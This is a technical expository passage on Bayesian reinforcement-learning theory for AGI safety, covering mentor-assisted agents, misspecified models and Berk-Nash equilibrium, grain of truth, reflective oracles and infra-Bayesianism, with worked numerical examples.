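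In a discussion of *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, Kosoy defends starting with strong assumptions that simplify the problem as far as possible while keeping some of the core difficulty, then relaxing them once the simplified problem is solved. An earlier scheme needed an advisor whose most likely action was always the best one. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* replaced this with a weaker requirement, in a setting where the agent can see its own rewards. Kosoy says a later scheme assumes even less.

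#### Asking for less

Other work assumes less about the advisor but provides a weaker guarantee. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, study an agent that collects its most probable candidates until they cover a fixed share of its belief, say 95 per cent, then chooses the policy with the best worst case among them. In the button example, this agent won't press on its own initiative until the good world's probability exceeds 0.95, whereas an ordinary Bayesian agent presses at 0.41.

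The agent asks a mentor for help at random, and more often when the mentor might earn much more than the agent's worst case. Cohen and Hutter assume only that the mentor's policy is on a countable list that the agent considers, and the environment needn't have a finite set of states. They prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as the mentor and that the probability of asking goes to zero. With a suitable list of candidates and enough pessimism, the agent is also very unlikely to cause any given event from a broad class unless the mentor has already caused it.

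Cohen and Hutter also warn against relying on a mentor to step in, because a mentor may not recognize a sequence of actions that leads to disaster. Kosoy's scheme requires the advisor to be sane in every state, rather than able to spot the agent's mistakes.

Plaut and colleagues' agent has no list of candidate environments. Instead, it assumes that what the mentor does in one state is nearly as good in similar states, and it asks for help when the current state is too far from those it has asked about. Some such assumption is necessary because, in general, an agent either asks constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, as Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) show in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*.

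In the 2025 paper, the agent's total shortfall compared with the mentor and its number of questions both grow more slowly than time. But the number of questions depends strongly on $n$, the number of dimensions needed to describe a state, and grows like $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ over $T$ steps. Ignoring constants, a million steps would take about 32,000 questions in one dimension and more than 500,000 in ten. Kosoy's agent can generalize much further from each answer because it starts with a short list of candidates that contains the truth.

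## A true environment that is missing from the set

Every result so far assumes that the true environment has positive prior probability. If the list of candidates omits it, the agent's model is *misspecified*. The posterior still sums to one over the candidates, so it can concentrate only on false ones.

### The closest candidate

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.6, and the agent's only candidates are 0.5 and 0.8. Each head multiplies the odds of 0.8 against 0.5 by 1.6, and each tail multiplies them by 0.4. The log odds therefore change on average by

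$$0.6\ln 1.6 + 0.4\ln 0.4 = -0.085$$

nats per toss, and the agent becomes certain that the coin is fair. Starting from even odds, it takes roughly 60 tosses on average to reach 99 to 1.

The drift of 0.085 is the difference between two KL divergences from the truth, 0.105 nats for the candidate 0.8 and 0.020 for 0.5. Robert Berk proved in 1966 that independent observations always work this way: the posterior concentrates on the candidates with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. For a finite list, this follows from the law of large numbers, since for any two candidates

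$$\frac1n \ln\frac{w_n(\nu)}{w_n(\nu')} \;\longrightarrow\; D(\mu\,\|\,\nu') - D(\mu\,\|\,\nu).$$

*Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2026), a survey of the economic literature, gives a version for a continuous range of candidates. In this version, the posterior probability of any closed set that excludes the closest candidates still falls exponentially.

(The theorem needs at least one candidate with a finite divergence. If every candidate rules out something that then happens, all the posteriors are zero and Bayes' rule has nothing to divide by.)

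The agent cannot tell from its posterior that the true environment is missing. After 1,000 tosses it has seen about 600 heads, and a fair coin would produce that many less than once in a billion runs of 1,000 tosses. The posterior still favors the fair coin because Bayes' rule only compares the candidates with each other, and a coin with a 0.8 chance of heads fits the data even worse.

#### What carries over from the earlier results

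The odds of a rival against the truth never rise on average, but the odds between two false candidates can. Here each toss multiplies the odds of 0.8 against 0.5 by an average of $0.6 \times 1.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 1.12$. The average odds therefore grow by 12 per cent per toss, so Ville's inequality doesn't apply to them, even though the odds go to zero in almost every run.

The martingale bound does apply to the odds raised to the power 0.384, because their average multiplier is 1 and they are a martingale again. With even prior odds, the probability that the odds ever reach 99 to 1 in favour of 0.8 is then between 14 and 17 per cent. If the coin were fair, it would be at most about 1 per cent.

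When the true environment is missing, the agent's total prediction error is limited only relative to that of the candidates. The *log loss* of a forecast is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. By the same argument as before, the total log loss of the agent's mixture exceeds that of any candidate $\nu$ by at most $\ln(1/w_0(\nu))$. With two candidates that start out equally likely, this limit is 0.69 nats, whatever the coin does. But the candidate 0.5 itself loses an average of 0.020 nats per toss relative to the truth, so its total excess loss keeps growing.

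The closest candidate also needn't be the most useful one. Suppose tosses come in pairs. The first lands heads with probability 0.9 and the second always copies it. The agent sees the first toss and wins a prize for guessing the second. Its candidates are:

- the first toss is fair, and the second copies it;
- both tosses land heads with probability 0.9, independently.

The divergence per pair is 0.368 nats for the candidate with the copying rule and 0.325 for the candidate with independent tosses, so the agent comes to believe the tosses are independent. It therefore always guesses heads and wins 90 per cent of the time, although copying the first toss would win every time. The posterior depends on how well a candidate predicts everything, including things that don't matter for the agent's choice.

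#### Equally close candidates

If two candidates are equally close to the true environment, the log odds between them have no drift. Esponda and Pouzo use Berk's example of a fair coin with candidates 0.25 and 0.75. Each toss multiplies or divides the odds by 3, so the log odds follow a symmetric random walk, which takes arbitrarily large positive and negative values. Whatever the prior, the posterior of each candidate keeps coming arbitrarily close to both one and zero.

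At toss 10,000, the agent is more than 99 per cent sure of one of the candidates in about 96 per cent of runs. Which one it favours depends on chance, and the average number of tosses until it is unsure again is infinite.

Symmetry can produce an exact tie between the candidates closest to the true environment. *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning* (Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack, 2020) describes an urn with four white balls, one red and one blue. An agent who wrongly believes that no colour makes up more than half of the six balls has two closest candidates. Both have three white balls, but one has two red and one blue, while the other has one red and two blue.

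### When actions decide which candidate is closest

An agent that acts can change which candidate is closest, because two candidates may be accurate about different actions. If $\sigma(a)$ is the share of the time that the agent takes action $a$, the relevant measure is the average divergence

$$K(\nu,\sigma) = \sum_a \sigma(a)\,D\big(\mu(\cdot\mid a)\,\|\,\nu(\cdot\mid a)\big).$$

The agent's belief then depends on its past actions, and its next action depends on that belief. In *Learning in mis-specified models and the possibility of cycles*, Nyarko (1991) showed that the agent's beliefs and actions may never settle.

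Nyarko's agent is a monopolist who doesn't know the demand curve. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2014) gives a version in which the price is either 2 or 10 and sales vary randomly around an average. The monopolist considers a range of demand lines that leaves out the true one. Two lines from that range are enough to produce a cycle.

| | Average sales at price 2 | Average sales at price 10 | Price with the higher revenue |
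| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Truth | 34 | 2 | 2 |
| Flat candidate | 34 | 10 | 10 |
| Steep candidate | 30 | 2 | 2 |

Each candidate is exactly right about demand at the price that is best under the other. Suppose the monopolist maximizes immediate revenue and currently believes in the flat candidate. It charges 10 and sells about 2 units, while the flat candidate predicts 10 units. If the noise is normal with variance 1, this observation favours the steep candidate by 32 nats on average. The monopolist then charges 2 and sells about 34 units, while the steep candidate predicts 30. Each such observation favours the flat candidate by 8 nats on average, so the monopolist returns to a price of 10 after about four periods.

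The monopolist switches between the two prices forever. In the long run it charges 10 in one period out of five, because the evidence from four periods at 2 balances the evidence from one period at 10. Its average revenue is 58.4, whereas always charging 2 would earn 68. If the list also contained the true line, the price would settle at 2.

### Berk-Nash equilibrium

Esponda and Pouzo introduced an equilibrium concept for such loops, named after Berk and John Nash. For a single agent, a distribution $\sigma$ over actions is a *Berk-Nash equilibrium* if there is a belief $w$ such that

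1. every action that $\sigma$ uses maximizes the expected immediate reward under $w$;
2. $w$ gives positive probability only to candidates that minimize $K(\nu,\sigma)$.

The same definition works for several players, each with their own list of candidate environments. When the list contains the true environment, every closest candidate predicts correctly for the actions the agent takes, as in Borkar and Varaiya's theorem. In a misspecified model, where the true environment is missing from the list, the agent's belief may be wrong even about those actions.

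In the monopolist's case, always charging the same price is not an equilibrium. If the monopolist always charges 2, the flat candidate is closer to the true environment, but 10 is the better price under that candidate. If it always charges 10, the steep candidate is closer, but 2 is the better price under that one. In the only equilibrium, the monopolist charges 10 one fifth of the time, which makes the two candidates equally close, and assigns probability 5/9 to the flat one, which makes the two prices equally attractive.

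With the full range of lines, the monopolist in equilibrium charges 10 only one time in 36 and believes in a single line under which both prices earn about 66.7. The prices actually earn 68 and 20, so the monopolist is wrong about both, including the one it charges almost all the time.

#### False beliefs that cost nothing

Another example from the 2014 paper shows that the harm a false belief does depends on how it is false. A worker pays progressive income tax but doesn't realize that the marginal rate rises with income. A worker who thinks tax is simply proportional to income learns the average rate and mistakes it for the marginal rate, which is higher, and so works too hard. If income shocks are normally distributed, a worker who thinks tax is a constant plus a fixed share of income learns the correct expected marginal rate at their own level of effort. This worker chooses exactly the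 right effort, although no progressive schedule is on their list.

#### Convergence to an equilibrium

Esponda and Pouzo prove that every game with finitely many actions and outcomes has at least one Berk-Nash equilibrium, under mild conditions on the candidates. They also prove that when small random shocks to the payoffs smooth the players' choices, behaviour that converges must converge to a Berk-Nash equilibrium. Conversely, behaviour can converge to any given equilibrium if the players ignore the future and make optimization mistakes that vanish over time, but players who optimize exactly may never reach it.

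Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, study what happens when actions don't settle. They show that under any policy, whether or not the action frequencies converge, the posterior concentrates on candidates whose average divergence, given the frequencies of past actions, is close to the minimum. So in the long run the frequencies determine the belief, the belief determines the next action, and that action moves the frequencies slightly. They approximate this process by a kind of differential equation whose stationary points are equilibria in a slightly broader sense, which allows a different belief to justify each action.

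In one example, an agent thinks that a yes-or-no outcome doesn't depend on its action, but each of its two actions makes the outcome it is betting against more likely. The agent keeps switching, and the fraction of the time it takes each action converges to one half.

In another example with three actions, even the shares don't converge. Taking any one action most of the time makes another look better, so the shares circle around the equilibrium forever. Each step changes the shares by less than the one before, so each cycle takes longer than the last by a constant factor. An observer could easily mistake a late stretch of the cycle for convergence.

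### Which limits are stable

Fudenberg and colleagues ask when an agent settles on one action forever, without assuming that payoffs have random shocks. They find that ties between candidates rule out some equilibria. Suppose that, under some action, two candidates tie as the closest to the true environment but make different predictions. If the agent kept taking that action, the odds between the two would wander like those for the fair coin, and the agent would become nearly certain of each in turn. The agent can therefore settle on the action only if it is optimal whichever of the two the agent believes. They call an action that meets this condition a *uniform* Berk-Nash equilibrium and prove that every action an agent settles on must be one, however patient the agent is.

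In their example, a seller can charge any whole number from 3 to 7. Customers' valuations are evenly spread between 3 and 7, but the seller thinks they are evenly spread either between 0 and 8 or between 2 and 10. At a price of 5, half the customers buy. Under the two candidate ranges, the share would be 3/8 and 5/8, which are equally close to the true share. The seller's best price is 5 if they believe the higher range is more probable, and 4 otherwise.

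A seller who maximizes immediate revenue charges 5 until a run of refusals makes the lower range more probable, then drops to 4. At that price three quarters of the customers buy, exactly as the higher range predicts, so the seller eventually returns to 5. The spells at 4 have a finite average length and those at 5 an infinite one. The share of customers who face a price of 5 therefore tends to one, yet the seller never stops switching. (The best price is in fact 3 or 4, each of which earns 3 per customer. A price of 5 earns 2.5.)

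A stronger condition gives stability. An action is *uniformly strict* if it is the only optimal one under every belief limited to the closest candidates for that action. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that an agent converges to such an action with probability as close to one as desired if its prior puts enough weight on candidates that predict nearly the same results for the action as the closest ones do. Only uniformly strict actions have this property. When the agent converges to one, its belief stays near the closest candidates, and the belief settles on a single candidate if there is no tie for closest.

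Several actions can be stable in this sense, and which one the agent settles on then depends on luck and the prior. In another of their examples, a firm chooses low or high output and a competitor responds. The competitor produces a lot with probability 2/3 if the firm's output is low and 1/3 if it is high. The firm doesn't realize that the competitor reacts, and its only candidates are fixed probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3. High output is best under the first candidate and low output is best under the second, so either choice produces data that confirm the belief that led to it.

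High output earns the firm 2.33 per period and low output 1.83. A firm with even prior odds settles on low output half the time. If it starts at 4 to 1 for the candidate 2/3, it settles on high output only one time in eight, since it has to get back to even odds first. More generally, an agent that believes its actions don't affect the outcome has a positive probability of settling on each uniformly strict equilibrium, starting from any prior that gives every candidate positive weight.

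#### Convergence of beliefs

In *Belief Convergence under Misspecified Learning*, Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2023) rank candidates by how accurately they predict, in a way that partly restores the martingale arguments that misspecification breaks. The power of 0.384 in the coin example is a simple case of such a repair. They use the ranking to derive conditions under which beliefs converge to a given limit from some or all initial beliefs. Their results cover finite lists of candidates, as Fudenberg and colleagues note, and don't need an explicit description of the agent's actions.

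"Belief Convergence under Misspecified Learning" also shows that when learning is slow, vanishingly small misspecification can cause extreme failures, even if the agent would learn the truth from a set that included the true environment. Its examples are agents who pay for information and people who learn from the actions of those before them.

When evidence against a rival grows slowly, a small error in the agent's list can make the posterior concentrate on that rival. In the earlier example of a fair coin and a rival whose bias fades like $1/\sqrt t$, the evidence against the rival grows only logarithmically. If the true coin is still fair but the list has a coin with heads probability 0.501 in its place, that candidate loses only two millionths of a nat per toss to the true coin on average. This rate stays constant, though, while the rival's predictions keep improving. After about four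 million tosses the rival is ahead on average, and the posterior then concentrates on it.

### Environments that contain other agents

Making the list long enough to avoid these problems is hard when the environment contains other agents who are also learning, because what they do depends on what they believe about the agent.

Suppose two players repeatedly choose heads or tails. One wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. Each player's candidates describe the opponent as a coin with some fixed bias. But each player responds to the history so far with whatever looks best, so neither behaves like a coin with a fixed bias. Both sets of candidates omit the true environment because both players are learning. Esponda and Pouzo point out that the assumption of a fixed opponent is generally false during learning but becomes accurate if behaviour settles.

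Kalai and Lehrer proved in 1993 that each player's forecasts of the game become correct, by merging of opinions, if each player's prior gives positive probability to the other's actual policy. They called this condition a *grain of truth*. Since each player also responds optimally to those forecasts, they end up close to a Nash equilibrium, where neither can gain more than a small amount by changing policy alone.

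It is hard to find a list that satisfies this condition for both players, because the list has to contain the best responses to beliefs over the list itself. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) give a small example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*. Policy $\pi_t$ cooperates until step $t$, or until the opponent defects, and defects from then on. Policy $\pi_\infty$ never defects first. This list also contains the best response to an opponent from the list, which is to cooperate until the opponent seems likely to defect soon and then defect for good.

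If we add tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response to a belief that includes it may no longer be on the list. Adding that response changes what the other player has to consider, and so on. According to Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than the environments it considers, so two such agents can't be on each other's lists. They also cite several proofs that certain desirable properties of a list are incompatible with a grain of truth.

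#### Reflective oracles

Their solution gives all the agents access to a *reflective oracle*. This is an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "does this randomized program output 1 with probability greater than $p$?", even about programs that consult the same oracle.

Such questions can lead to paradoxes, because a program could query the oracle about whether the program is more likely to output 1 than 0, and then output the less likely one. The oracle avoids the contradiction by answering at random. If it answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and neither answer is false. By definition, the oracle can answer at random only when the probability equals $p$ or when the program may fail to produce an output.

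Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein use such an oracle to construct a class of policies that contains every computable policy and the best responses to beliefs over the class. An algorithm can approximate the oracle ever more closely, but it cannot compute how close the approximation is. The class is infinite, so it doesn't give an agent a short list of policies to work through.

A grain of truth also isn't enough if the players don't know the rest of their environment, because a Bayes-optimal player may then avoid exploring, as the previous section explains. If all the players instead use Thompson sampling over the class, they converge to approximate Nash equilibria in any unknown computable environment.

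### Environments that contain the agent

The candidates may also have to describe the agent itself. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study this problem for AIXI. AIXI treats its policy as outside the environment, like a person playing a video game. One could instead have it predict its actions and observations together, as products of the same world. But AIXI's choices are harder to compute than anything its candidates can describe, so no candidate generates the whole history.

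Wyeth and Hutter show that, for some sequences of actions, the joint predictor never reliably learns even an environment where each observation simply copies the last action. This is partly because it treats the agent's own actions as evidence about the world, like the program in the example of the two boxes. Rescaling its probabilities to add up to one at each step lets it learn every deterministic environment. Wyeth and Hutter assume that an adversary picks the actions, and they don't know whether the agent would ever choose such a sequence itself.

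They regard a version of AIXI with a reflective oracle as an excellent approach to the problem, because its candidate environments can describe the agent's own behaviour. Its serious limitation is that it still assumes unlimited computation, so it is unclear how such an agent would treat a chance to improve itself. A related design, Self-AIXI, is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment. It too has to assume that an optimal policy is among those it considers, which a reflective oracle can ensure.

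#### Sets of probability distributions

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory by Kosoy and Alexander Appel, does not require a candidate to specify everything about the environment. Each candidate is a set of probability distributions, and the true environment only has to lie somewhere in that set. The agent chooses the policy with the best worst case over the set.

In the example with pairs of tosses, a candidate could be the set of all environments in which the second toss copies the first. This candidate makes no prediction about the first toss, so it can't be wrong about that toss. Copying the first toss wins every time in every environment in the set, so the agent does that, whereas the agent with two fully specified candidates ended up always guessing heads.

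A guarantee that covers every environment in the set can be no stronger than what the agent can achieve in the worst one. If the agent widens the set to include environments where the second toss can be anything, the best it can guarantee is to be right half the time, by guessing at random.
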